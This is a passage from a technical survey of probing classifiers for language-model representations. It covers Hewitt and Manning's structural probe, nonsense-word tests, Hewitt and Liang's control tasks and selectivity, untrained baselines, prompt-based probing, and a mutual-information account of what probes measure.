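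Liu and colleagues tried stronger probes on ELMo to find out why a linear probe did poorly on some tasks. On grammatical error detection, the linear probe scored 29.4 and an MLP scored 47.5. Another task was to name the phrase three levels above a word in the parse tree. The linear probe scored 67.5, the MLP 78.8, and a small LSTM followed by a linear layer 85.0, although the LSTM probe had slightly fewer parameters than the MLP. The LSTM could combine information from several words, whereas the MLP received only one word's vector. Since even the MLP did better than the linear probe, the linear probe's limits caused part of its poor performance.

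For word pairs, the probe received both vectors and their coordinate-by-coordinate product. Without the product, a linear probe can only add a score for the first word to a score for the second, so it can't test whether the two match. One task was to decide whether a dependency links two words, with one random wrong partner for each correct one. This is easier than parsing, which requires picking the correct partner from all the other words in the sentence. Edge probing is easier still in this respect, because the probe is given two linked words and only has to classify the relation. That helps to explain why static vectors reach 80 on dependency relations.

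### The structural probe

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, tested whether a representation contains a whole tree, which separate decisions about word pairs don't show. Their stricter hypothesis was that the distances between a sentence's word vectors match the distances in its dependency tree. The tree distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. These distances are enough to recover the tree, except for the directions of its links, because the linked words are exactly those at distance 1.

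The raw vectors also contain information about meaning, spelling and much else, so their distances are unlikely to match the tree directly. The probe therefore learns a matrix B that keeps and rescales the useful directions. For words i and j with vectors hᵢ and hⱼ, its predicted distance is

‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

which is the squared length of the difference between the two vectors after B transforms them. Training looks for the B that minimises the total error over all the parsed sentences s:

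Σₛ (1/|s|²) Σᵢⱼ | tree distance(i, j) − ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² |

Here |s| is the number of words in the sentence. A sentence has |s|² ordered pairs of words, so dividing by |s|² stops long sentences from dominating. The probe learns only B, which is the same for all sentences.

Take "dogs chase cats", where "chase" is the root and both nouns depend on it. Suppose that an encoder represents the words with three numbers each, and that the third mainly separates nouns from verbs:

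| Word | Original vector | After B |
|---|---|---|
| dogs | (1, 0, 3) | (1, 0) |
| chase | (0, 0, −2) | (0, 0) |
| cats | (0, 1, 2) | (0, 1) |

The original squared distances are 26 for dogs–chase, 17 for chase–cats and 3 for dogs–cats, so the two nouns are closest together. A matrix B that drops the third coordinate gives squared distances of 1, 1 and 2. These equal the tree distances, so the training error for this sentence is zero.

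To turn distances into a tree, Hewitt and Manning compute the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. They then measure the percentage of links that are correct, called the undirected unlabelled attachment score (UUAS). With B applied, the links are dogs–chase and chase–cats, which are both correct, so the UUAS is 100%. If they used the original vectors, the links would be dogs–cats and chase–cats. Only the second is correct, so the UUAS would be 50%.

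The probe uses squared distances because they fit better in practice. Hewitt and Manning left the reason open, but geometry probably explains part of it. If a verb is at (0, 0) and its two dependent nouns are at (1, 0) and (0, 1), the ordinary distance between the nouns is about 1.41, but their distance in the tree is 2. Placing the nouns on opposite sides of the verb would fix this, but not if the verb had a third dependent, because three points can't all be opposite one another. With squared distances, any tree can fit exactly, given enough dimensions. Each link can be a vector of length 1 perpendicular to all the others, and each word's position can be the sum of the links between it and the root. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance between two words is then the number of links on the path between them.

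A second probe finds the root and the direction of the links. It uses another matrix, trained so that the squared length of each transformed vector matches the word's depth, which is its number of links from the root. In the example, the squared lengths are already 0 for "chase" and 1 for each noun. The shallowest word is the root, and in any link the deeper word depends on the other.

Hewitt and Manning trained and tested the probes on the Penn Treebank, a standard corpus of parsed English text. The table gives the percentage of correct links, the correlation between true and predicted distances, and the percentage of sentences in which the depth probe found the root.

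| Representation | Correct links | Distance correlation | Correct root |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each word linked to the next | 48.9 | 0.58 | 2.9 |
| ELMo's context-independent vectors | 26.8 | 0.44 | 54.3 |
| Average of those vectors, weighted towards nearby words | 51.7 | 0.61 | 54.3 |
| Untrained LSTM on those vectors | 59.8 | 0.73 | 64.4 |
| ELMo, first LSTM layer | 77.0 | 0.83 | 86.5 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 0.85 | 88.0 |
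| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7 | 0.87 | 90.1 |

Linking each word to the next gets almost half the links right because many English dependencies are between neighbours. Comparing ELMo with the untrained LSTM is more useful, since the two have the same capacity. Training added 17 points, and the untrained network's trees were mostly simple variations on the chain that links each word to the next. The table doesn't include an untrained BERT, so it gives weaker evidence about how much of BERT's score comes from training.

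Hewitt and Manning limited the number of dimensions that the probe's linear map B projects to and found no improvement beyond 64 or 128, although the original vectors have 768 or 1,024. This suggests that the information the probe uses lies in a small part of the vector space, but it doesn't show whether the model uses those directions.

Hewitt and Manning expected a deep network to parse more accurately from the same vectors, but the result would be weaker evidence of how the vectors are arranged. Hewitt's blog post *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* explains why a language model might need this arrangement. The sentence "The chef who went to the store was out of food" contains the string "the store was out of food", but the chef ran out, not the store. In the parse tree, "was" is at distance 1 from "chef" and 4 from "store".

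### Later versions

The structural probe's trees don't name the relations between words. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) evaluate this probe alongside the Polar Probe, a 2024 extension that encodes the relation in the direction of the difference between two transformed vectors. The Polar Probe is trained on the structural probe's error plus a second term that compares pairs of links. Links with the same relation, such as two subject links, should point the same way (a cosine of 1), and links with different relations should be perpendicular (a cosine of 0). In the "dogs chase cats" example, the subject link runs from the verb along (1, 0) and the object link along (0, 1), so they are perpendicular. For the Polar Probe to succeed, subject links in other sentences would also have to point along (1, 0).

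*A Non-Linear Structural Probe* (2021) replaces the structural probe's linear transformation with a non-linear one, in case the encoder stores trees in a curved form. The Poincaré probe uses hyperbolic space, which expands exponentially with distance from the centre, as the number of branches in a tree can with depth. According to *Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models* (2022), it recovered trees from BERT's intermediate layers better than a probe in Euclidean space did.

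The language and annotation also affect what a probe finds. *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022) reports an experiment on multilingual BERT in which a single linear probe recovered tree distances in every language tested, so the languages appear to share a subspace for syntax. It also describes a comparison in which, for most languages, ELMo and BERT scored higher with Universal Dependencies than with a variant closer to surface word order. A tree score therefore partly measures how well a representation matches one theory of grammar.

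### Nonsense words

A probe could find many of the links in a parse tree from the meanings of the words, since "dogs", "chase" and "cats" suggest who is involved in the chasing even without grammar. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, tested this with "Jabberwocky" sentences, named after Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem. They replaced many of the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in the test sentences of an English treebank with invented words that had the same grammatical form. "Dogs chase cats" might become "plorts frim glaves". The correct tree is unchanged, so a probe that relied only on syntax should do equally well.

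They trained the probes on normal sentences and tested them on both kinds. The encoders were the large versions of BERT, RoBERTa (a retrained version of BERT) and GPT-2, a transformer that predicts text from left to right. Besides the structural probe, they used a perceptron probe, which has the same distance function but is trained directly to predict the correct spanning tree.

All the scores fell. With the perceptron probe, the share of correct links dropped by an average of 15.4 points, but the three models still beat the baselines, and BERT kept a lead of 20.4 points over static word vectors with position information added. The structural probe's results were less favourable to the models. One baseline ignored the words and gave the most typical tree for a sentence of that length. BERT's lead over it in distance correlation shrank from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's from 0.074 to 0.017.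 GPT-2 scored 0.580, just below the 0.584 of a baseline that linked each word to the next.

Hall Maudslay and Cotterell suggest that the fault may lie with the probes rather than with the models' grasp of syntax, since the probes were trained on sentences where meaning was a useful cue. A fairer test would also train the probes on nonsense sentences, but there were too few invented words for that. Some of the drop could also come from the loss of grammatical information about individual words. A familiar verb such as "chase" normally takes an object, but "frim" gives no such clue, and an encoder that has never encountered the word may represent it poorly.

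They also objected that the task is too simple to support broad claims about syntax. A sentence of n words has nⁿ⁻² possible trees without directions or labels, which is only 125 for five words. With directions and 36 possible relations, the number is

5 × 125 × 36⁴ ≈ 1.05 billion

A probe can do well without information from the sentence by learning which of the 125 trees are common, as the strong word-free baseline shows.

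### Distant words and deep structures

An average score can hide systematic failures, because easy links outnumber hard ones. Diego-Simón and colleagues examined the structural and Polar probes link by link. They trained the probes on layer 16 of BERT-large and of two newer language models, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B, then tested them on ordinary text and on 80,000 generated sentences.

Accuracy fell as linked words moved further apart. In sentences such as "The cat quickly and silently walks", the adverbs separate the subject from its verb without adding a competing noun. A distance of three words reduced accuracy on the subject–verb link by about 40 percentage points. The Polar Probe's accuracy declined more slowly than the structural probe's, possibly because learning the relations made it less dependent on distance.

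The probes also did worse deeper in the tree. In ordinary text, they did no better at depth 10 than the model's raw distances, which need no training. To separate depth from distance, Diego-Simón and colleagues used nested sentences such as "The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves". The innermost subject and verb, "fox protects", are always adjacent, but adding levels of nesting still made the link harder to find. Within these sentences, however, accuracy was lower for the outer pairs, which are shallower but farther apart. "Mouse" and "moves", for example, are nine positions apart. Distance therefore had a stronger effect than depth.

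The bias towards nearby words causes errors even in short sentences. In "The mouse by the cat moves", the Polar Probe tends to link "moves" to both "mouse" and "cat". It made more errors when the two nouns had the same number, and also when the verb did not agree with its subject. It made fewer of these errors on BERT-large than on the left-to-right models, perhaps because BERT-large uses the words on both sides. Hewitt's post gave a more encouraging example, in which the subject and verb stayed close in four sentences with an increasing number of nouns between them. But the subject was singular and the other nouns plural, which is the easier case, and Hewitt left a full study to future work.

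These failures may come from the probe, the model or both. Most dependencies in the training text link adjacent words, so the probe can reduce its error by learning to favour neighbours. If the model encodes syntax in a curved form, a linear probe will distort it. The model may fail to represent some dependencies, but the probe's errors alone can't show this, because they need not match the model's choice of verb form.

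### What survives the objections

The claim that the vectors contain whole parse trees was too strong as a general description. The probes reliably recover many short, shallow links, but their accuracy falls on long and nested ones, where a tree differs most from a chain of words. There is better evidence that training makes syntax more decodable. Diego-Simón and colleagues found that, overall, their probes identified links far more accurately than either a baseline built on word distance or the models' raw vectors, so the bias towards neighbours is unlikely to explain the whole score.

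They also found that a word's surprisal, a measure of how unpredictable it is in context, had little effect on accuracy. If the probes mainly detected likely combinations of words, they should have been much less accurate on unexpected words. The surprisal result can be reconciled with the results on nonsense sentences if the probes depend more on the encoder recognising the words than on the sentence making sense. An unexpected word such as "ideas" in "colourless green ideas sleep furiously" is still a familiar noun, unlike an invented word.

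*Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) tests the overlap between syntax and vocabulary by reversing the direction of the probe. It predicts a model's vectors from a list of features, then removes one group of features and measures how much worse the prediction becomes. If syntax were only a by-product of word identity, removing the syntactic features while keeping the word features should make no difference. Shen, Bentum and colleagues report that syntactic and lexical features contribute independently. Their syntactic features include part of speech, dependency relation and depth in the tree, but also word position and sentence length, so some of the independent contribution may come from word order and length.

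## Control tasks and selectivity

Another problem is that syntax and vocabulary overlap, so a probe can learn grammatical labels by memorising words. For example, "the" is a determiner in almost any sentence. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, measured the accuracy of memorising on the Penn Treebank, which has 45 part-of-speech tags. They ignored context and gave each word its most frequent tag in the training text, which was correct for 89.9% of the test words.

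A probe can learn which part-of-speech tag goes with each word from any vector that identifies the word. Zhang and Bowman gave each word a fixed random vector, and a probe trained on these vectors scored 90.2%. The vectors contained nothing about grammar, so the probe must have learned the tags from its training labels. Part of a high score on ELMo or BERT could also come from the probe learning the tags this way, rather than from parts of speech encoded in the vectors.

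In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure how much a probe can memorise. They trained the same kind of probe on the same vectors, but gave it a control task, in which the labels have nothing to do with grammar.

### Building a control task

In "the dogs chase the cats", the word type "the" has two tokens. To build the control task for parts of speech, Hewitt and Liang draw one of the 45 tags at random for each word type in the vocabulary. They draw common tags more often, so that the control labels are about as varied as the real ones. Every token then gets its type's label, in the training text and the test text alike. If C(v) is the label drawn for type v, the labels for a sentence of T words are

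C(x₁), C(x₂), …, C(x_T)

Each word gets a random label and keeps it in every sentence. If "dogs" gets the label "preposition", it has that label even in "trouble dogs him", where it is a verb.

The dependency task needs a different construction. For each word, the probe has to give the position of the word it depends on, called its head. A fixed random position would not work as a label, because position 12 doesn't exist in a sentence of five words. Hewitt and Liang therefore draw one of three rules for each word type, with equal probability: attach to itself, to the first word or to the last word. One possible draw gives these labels:

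| Position | Word | Real tag | Control tag | Real head | Control rule | Control head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the | determiner | adverb | 2 | last word | 5 |
| 2 | dogs | plural noun | preposition | 3 | itself | 2 |
| 3 | chase | verb | plural noun | root | first word | 1 |
| 4 | the | determiner | adverb | 5 | last word | 5 |
| 5 | cats | plural noun | verb | 3 | first word | 1 |

Grammatical information does not help a probe predict the control labels. The probe has to identify each word from its vector and memorize that word's label. It can only guess the labels of words that did not occur in training. Its highest expected accuracy is therefore the share of test tokens whose type occurred in training, plus the share that are new but guessed correctly. If 95% of test tokens were of types seen in training and guesses were right 10% of the time, the ceiling would be 0.95 + 0.05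 × 0.10, or 95.5%.

Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A probe is selective if it does well on the real labels and badly on the random ones. Selectivity does not measure how much of the accuracy comes from the representation, because a control accuracy of 71% shows that the probe can memorise many words but does not show that it learned the real tags this way. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) also objects that control tasks remove the ambiguity of words like "love", so that a look-up table is the best possible solution.

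### Selectivity of probes on ELMo

Hewitt and Liang tested several probes on ELMo's first LSTM layer, using about 40,000 training sentences from the Penn Treebank. To predict tags, they compared a linear probe with MLPs that had 1,000 units per hidden layer. To predict dependency edges, they used a bilinear probe in place of the linear one. It scores each pair of words as hⱼᵀAhᵢ, where A is a learned matrix, and chooses the highest-scoring word j as the head of word i.

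The table gives accuracy in percent. The MLPs in the table have one hidden layer. Hewitt and Liang picked the settings of the tuned probes by hand to combine high accuracy with high selectivity.

| Probe | Tags | Control | Selectivity | Edges | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear or bilinear, default | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| MLP, default | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
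| Linear or bilinear, dropout | 97.1 | 67.3 | 29.8 | 90.4 | 73.7 | 16.7 |
| MLP, dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 | 93.8 | 93.1 | 0.7 |
| Linear or bilinear, tuned | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 | 91.0 | 83.1 | 7.9 |
| MLP, tuned | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 | 90.5 | 84.3 | 6.2 |

The default MLP probe scores only 0.1 points higher than the default linear probe on the real tags, but almost 22 points higher on the random tags. Its advantage on the real tags is therefore no reason to think that it found information about parts of speech that the linear probe missed.

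The edge results are harder to interpret. The default MLP beats the bilinear probe by 3.3 points on real edges, but it is slightly more accurate on the control task than on the real one. This doesn't mean that ELMo lacks information about dependencies, because the control task is easier. It has only three rules, each trivial to apply once the probe has identified the word, whereas finding a real head requires comparing the word with the rest of the sentence. Selectivity depends on how hard the real task is as well as on how much the probe memorises, so a score of 6.6 on edges can't be compared directly with one of 26.0 on tags. After tuning, the most accurate edge probe was an MLP with two hidden layers, which is not in the table. Its selectivity was only 3.0, but its accuracy was 92.8%, against 91.0% for the bilinear probe. This suggests that ELMo encodes information about trees that a bilinear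 function can't extract, and that a researcher who always chose the most selective probe would miss.

Hewitt and Liang also trained ten default MLPs and ten linear probes on part-of-speech tags and compared their mistakes. The MLPs were better at telling adjectives from nouns in phrases such as "rental equipment". But they often mislabelled words like "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as plural proper nouns, when the treebank tags them as singular. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the MLP combined two separate clues, a plural ending and a proper name, into a label. If so, the probe learned the distinction itself rather than extracting one already encoded in ELMo's representations.

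### Restricting the probe

Researchers can make a probe more selective by limiting what it can learn. When Hewitt and Liang cut the MLP's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, its accuracy on tags fell by 0.1 points and its control accuracy fell by 12.2. Ten units are apparently enough to separate parts of speech but not to distinguish thousands of words. For edges, they used weight decay, which penalises large weights. This raised the MLP's selectivity from −0.7 to 6.2 but lowered its accuracy by 1.8 points.

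Dropout, the most popular restriction at the time, sets a random share of a probe's inputs and hidden units to zero at each training step. It slightly lowered the MLP's selectivity for tags, from 4.5 to 4.1, but raised the bilinear probe's selectivity for edges from 6.6 to 16.7. (Hewitt and Liang's text gives 16.7 for the default bilinear probe, but their results table shows that it is the figure with dropout.) Training on fewer sentences worked for tags, probably because a general rule takes fewer examples to learn than a list of words does. For edges, it reduced accuracy on the real task too much to be useful.

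The number of weights explains only part of the difference between probes, because an MLP's non-linear step makes memorising easier even when the probes are nearly the same size. ELMo's vectors have 1,024 numbers, so a linear probe for 45 tags needs about 46,000 weights and the default MLP more than a million. But the tuned linear probe first reduces its input to ten dimensions, which gives it about 10,700 weights, nearly the same as an MLP with ten hidden units. The linear probe's control accuracy was 64.0%, compared with 80.6% for that MLP.

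Selectivity also depends on how long the control probe trains. In *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories*, Starace, Papakostas and colleagues (2023) probed RoBERTa with an MLP and reported 96% on tags, 63% on the control task and a selectivity of 33, far above the 4.5 of the default MLP on ELMo. But they used a different treebank with only 17 tags, and they stopped training the control probe after as many updates as the real one had needed. If random labels take longer to learn than real tags, stopping then lowers the control score. We therefore can't conclude from the two selectivity figures that the RoBERTa probe was less able to memorise.

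### Untrained baselines

Unlike a control task, which changes the labels, an untrained baseline keeps them and replaces the trained network with an untrained one. Conneau and colleagues had used untrained encoders for sentence vectors. Zhang and Bowman used them for individual words and also varied how much labelled text the probe received.

They trained LSTMs of similar size with different objectives, on text from the same source, and compared them with untrained LSTMs. The probe was an MLP with 1,000 hidden units. It predicted parts of speech and supertags, a set of 1,327 detailed tags that describe how a word combines with the phrases around it. For example, the supertag of a transitive verb records that it takes one noun phrase on its right and another on its left. The table gives the probe's accuracy, in percent, on the first layer of each LSTM. The language model is a pair of LSTMs,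 one reading in each direction, trained on 63 million sentences.

| Probe's training text | Most frequent tag per word | Untrained LSTM | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech, all | 89.9 | 93.7 | 96.7 |
| Parts of speech, 10% | 88.6 | 90.5 | 96.0 |
| Parts of speech, 1% | 81.8 | 74.5 | 94.8 |
| Supertags, all | 71.6 | 85.4 | 93.0 |
| Supertags, 10% | 68.3 | 77.0 | 90.1 |
| Supertags, 1% | 62.3 | 60.9 | 83.9 |

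When the probe is trained on all the labelled text, the language model scores only 3 points higher than the untrained network on part-of-speech tagging. With 1% of the text, it scores more than 20 points higher, and the untrained network does worse than giving each word its most frequent tag. Training the language model therefore makes a large difference, but this is hard to see when the probe has abundant labels.

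Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probe on the untrained network was memorising combinations of neighbouring words. A random LSTM still mixes some information about the surrounding words into each word's vector, and with enough examples a probe can learn which tag goes with which combination. To test this, they trained probes to identify a neighbouring word from the LSTM's hidden state. Probes on the untrained networks did better than probes on any trained network, so the trained networks' advantage on tags can't come from holding more information about which words are nearby.

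The amount of labelled text used to train the probe can change which network appears better. With all of the text, the untrained LSTM beat the first layer of an attention-based autoencoder trained on 63 million sentences, by 93.7% to 91.8%. With 1% of it, the autoencoder led by 80.1% to 74.5%. A single comparison with an untrained network therefore shows little unless the researcher also reports how much data the probe had. This dependence on data later became the basis of a separate family of measures.

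### Why ELMo's layers change places

Hewitt and Liang found that part-of-speech probes are more selective on ELMo's second layer than on its first. Several earlier studies had found that probes are more accurate on the first layer, which seemed to show that it represents parts of speech better. Hewitt and Liang also probed an LSTM with random weights that received ELMo's learned word vectors as input. The control accuracies below are their reported accuracies minus their reported selectivities.

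| Network | Linear: tags | Control | Selectivity | MLP: tags | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained LSTM | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 95.5 | 1.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 88.2 | 8.8 |

From the first layer to the second, the linear probe's accuracy falls by 0.6 points on the real tags and 6.0 on the random ones, so its selectivity rises by 5.4. Hewitt and Liang attribute this to the first layer being closer to the word vectors, which makes it easier for a probe to identify each word and use its identity to predict the tag. Word identity alone could account for the first layer's slightly higher accuracy on the real tags.

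But the results don't show which ELMo layer represents parts of speech better, because the second layer's gain in selectivity comes entirely from its lower control score. A layer that scored 90% on tags and 50% on the control task would have a selectivity of 40, higher than either ELMo layer, although tags would be harder to decode from it.

The reversal also doesn't hold for every probe. Hewitt and Liang describe the second layer as more selective across all their probes, but the bilinear edge probe's selectivity was 6.7 on the first layer and 6.2 on the second. Among the edge probes, only the MLP was more selective on the second layer, scoring 1.4 there and −1.0 on the first.

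Another reason for caution about the first layer's lead is that Zhang and Bowman found the same pattern in untrained LSTMs, where parts of speech were easier to decode from the first layer (93.7%) than from the second (90.5%). Those networks had learned nothing, so the difference must come from the architecture. A gap between two layers of a trained network is evidence about what the network learned only if the gap differs from the one in its untrained version.

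Selectivity is more informative for comparing the second layer with the untrained LSTM. Their part-of-speech accuracies are almost the same, and with the MLP the untrained network is slightly ahead, but the linear probe's control accuracy is 10.5 points lower on the second layer. The probe reaches nearly the same accuracy on real tags with much less access to word identity, so it must be relying on something that ELMo learned in training, which accuracy alone would not show. Zhang and Bowman's experiment with 1% of the labels supports the same conclusion.

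### The objection from prompting

The two kinds of baseline can disagree about which probe is best. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) had GPT-2 itself produce the label, in place of the usual classifier. GPT-2 receives a sentence, a separator and the word to label, then predicts the next token. Li and colleagues added a symbol to its vocabulary for each tag, and the most probable symbol is the answer. Training leaves GPT-2's weights frozen and adjusts only a prefix of 200 "virtual tokens", vectors placed in front of the input to steer the model.

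They compared this method with an MLP and logistic regression on both the trained GPT-2 and a copy with random weights. Always choosing the most common tag would give 12.58% accuracy on the real task.

| Probe | GPT-2: tags | Control | Random GPT-2: tags | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 94.28 | 74.48 | 13.14 | 7.66 |
| MLP | 94.01 | 69.58 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Logistic regression | 89.56 | 48.75 | 38.84 | 35.76 |

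On the random network, the prompt scored barely higher than always guessing the most common tag, which suggests that it can learn very little by itself. Yet on the trained network it reached 74.48% on the control task, so its selectivity was the lowest of the three probes, at 19.80. Li and colleagues attribute this contradiction to Hewitt and Liang's faulty assumption that only the probe can learn the random labels. If that were true, the control score would be the same for every network, but it dropped sharply for all three probes when GPT-2's weights were random. The control score therefore depends on the representation as well as the probe.

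That is correct, so control accuracy is not a pure measure of the probe's capacity. But this is less damaging to selectivity than it seems. Hewitt and Liang had already pointed out that the probe must identify each word from its vector, and their account of ELMo's layers depends on this being easier with some vectors than others. It does matter for the comparison of logistic regression and the MLP on GPT-2, because the logistic regression used only the last layer while the MLP used a mixture of all layers. Their difference in selectivity may therefore partly reflect how easily words can be identified from each input.

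The objection also doesn't rule out memorisation by the prompt. Li and colleagues generated the random labels themselves, so GPT-2's frozen weights can't contain them. GPT-2 can identify the word, but the prefix must have learned the link from word to label in training, for enough words to cover roughly three quarters of the test examples. The prefix is large enough to make this plausible. GPT-2's vectors have 768 numbers each, so even one vector per virtual token gives the prefix about 150,000 trainable numbers, compared with about 37,000 weights in a logistic regression with 48 tags.

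A prefix works by steering the computations of the network behind it, and a network with random weights has no useful computations to steer. This explains the prompt's failure on the random network more simply than a lack of capacity does. Li and colleagues consider much the same explanation and acknowledge that their method still has parameters that could learn the task. The control score is more relevant for judging the 94.28%, because it measures what the prefix can memorise with the same trained network that produced that result.

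The random GPT-2 is also an unusually weak baseline, with probes scoring below 50%, whereas Zhang and Bowman's untrained LSTM reached 93.7%. Architecture may not be the only cause, because the studies used different data and Li and colleagues trained their probes for only one pass. Still, a large gain over an untrained network can mean that the untrained network was hard for probes to decode. The control task helps to identify what a probe uses. On random GPT-2, the MLP scored almost as well on random tags as on real ones, so most of its 47.89% probably came from recognising words.

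### Adapting the controls to other tasks

Researchers still use control tasks, though not always in their original form. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) applied linear probes to two Pythia language models at 19 training checkpoints, and defined decodability as selectivity instead of accuracy. Some of their probes predicted how likely a word is after the previous one. Because these probes could memorise word pairs, the control task assigned a random label to each pair instead of each word. They also used the control for a second measure, the share of the model's training signal that falls along a probe's directions, and subtracted the control probe's result from the real probe's.

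Control tasks are less suitable when the label doesn't belong to a single word. In *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, Aduah and Meyer (2025) built a control task for parts of speech in six languages, but not for news topics, which belong to whole texts, or for named entities, which can span several words. For those two tasks, they used untrained networks as the baseline. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) argues that word-type controls are irrelevant for probes that predict the number of characters in a word, since recognising a word gives no basis for counting its letters. More generally, a control task measures nothing if no test word occurs in the training data, because control accuracy is then limited to chance.

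A control can overturn a result that looks convincing. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) tested whether MLP decoders could recover an object's colour from the internal states of six language models. For one Llama model, the correct answer was among the decoder's top ten guesses 82.4% of the time. But the control score was 88.2%, and for all six models it was at least as high as the score on the real task. There were only about eight colours, so a decoder could succeed by learning the list of colours and ignoring the model's state.

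Some recent work uses shuffled labels, which do not test the same thing as a control task. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes a control task as assigning random labels to inputs, but omits the rule that a word type keeps its label. That rule allows a probe to use memorised labels on new text. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) assigns one random answer letter to each question about an image and trains a probe on these letters to check its capacity, but scores the probe on held-out questions, using cross-validation. If each question occurs only once, memorising the training labels cannot help on those questions, and even a very powerful probe should score about 25%, the chance level for four letters. The control would then not measure capacity, and selectivity would equal accuracy above chance.

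Shuffling labels can still test whether a particular cue explains a probe's accuracy, if the shuffling preserves that cue. *Refit the Probe* (2026) swaps whole label sequences between inputs, which preserves any regular link between a label and its position. On the task of tracking whether a count is odd or even, control accuracy stayed between 49.8% and 50.2% while the real probes were almost perfect, so position alone couldn't explain their success. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) combines shuffled labels with a classifier that receives only short strings of characters from the text, to measure how well surface wording predicts the label.

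Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, replaced word types with positions. They studied two language models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, as they wrote out intermediate steps before answering a question. They copied the hidden state at one token of this text into a second run, in which the model had to answer immediately. They labelled the state "recovering" if the model then answered correctly and "failed" if it did not, and trained a linear probe to predict the label from the state.

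States early in the text recover the answer more often than later ones, so a probe could score well by estimating a state's position and predicting the success rate there. Mehrafarin and Konstas built two controls for this. The origin control assigns the same random label to all states at a given position, such as the tenth token of every text. It is the closest equivalent of Hewitt and Liang's task, with positions instead of words. The within-position control shuffles the real labels among the states at each position. Each position keeps its true success rate, but the label no longer depends on which question the state came from.

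Each probe's score is the probability that it ranks a random recovering state above a random failed one, so 0.5 is chance. The figures are averages over 25 reasoning tasks.

| Model | Real labels | Origin control | Within-position control |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.552 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.532 |

Position gives the probes only a small advantage, and the real score was higher than the within-position control for every task and both models. The margin was not always meaningful. For Qwen on causal judgement questions, the real score was 0.524 and the margin 0.042. The controls also address only position. Neither control gives each word type a fixed label, so a probe could still benefit from learning, for example, that states at numbers recover the answer more often than states at ordinary words. A probe could also score above the control by recognising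 easy questions, in which many states recover the answer, because shuffling labels across questions removes that cue only from the control.

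## How much a representation holds and how easily it can be read

Control tasks help show whether a probe could have memorised its labels, but they leave open what its accuracy should estimate. One view is that it should estimate how much information the representation contains about a property, and another is that it should estimate how easily a probe can extract that information. The two views lead to opposite advice about which probe to choose, and the first implies that a language model can never add to the information in its input.

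### Mutual information

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, defend the first answer. They define probing as estimating the mutual information between a representation R and a label T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

The entropy H(T) is the average uncertainty about the label before anyone looks at the representation, and H(T | R) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. Both are measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. With four equally common labels, H(T) is 2 bits. If the representation always narrows the choice to two equally likely labels, H(T | R) is 1 bit, so the representation contains 1 bit of information about the label.

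Nobody knows the true probabilities, so researchers use a probe's probabilities instead. They measure its cross-entropy, the average of −log₂ of the probability that it gives to the correct label. This equals

H(T | R) + the average divergence between the true probabilities and the probe's

Because the divergence is never negative, a probe can, in expectation, underestimate the mutual information but not overestimate it. If the probe in the example had a cross-entropy of 1.3 bits, the estimate would be 0.7 bits instead of 1.

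A better probe gives a closer estimate of how much information a representation holds, so Pimentel and colleagues advise researchers to use the one that predicts best, however complex it is. This contradicts Hupkes and colleagues, among others, who prefer linear probes. Pimentel and colleagues' argument also removes the distinction between extracting a property and learning the task, because no probe can predict the labels better than the information in the representation allows. They see no reason to penalise memorisation either, since people learn words partly by memorising them.

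### Why a model can't add information

The data processing inequality, which Alain and Bengio applied to the layers of an image classifier, also applies to a sentence S and the vectors that BERT computes from it:

I(T; BERT(S)) ≤ I(T; S)

BERT computes the vectors from the sentence alone, so they can't contain more information about its syntax than the sentence does. Pimentel and colleagues assume that BERT never produces the same vector for two different words or contexts. In that case the vectors determine the sentence, so they contain exactly as much information about its syntax as the sentence does.

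The claim that a model "encodes" syntax is uninformative if it means only that the vectors contain information about the parse tree, because that is true of any representation that keeps different sentences distinct, including the raw text. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of assigning a unique whole number to every sentence. The number has the same mutual information with any property of the sentence as BERT's vectors do, but it is far less useful. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that a perfect probe would reveal facts about language, such as how much context helps to determine a word's part of speech, but nothing about the representation.

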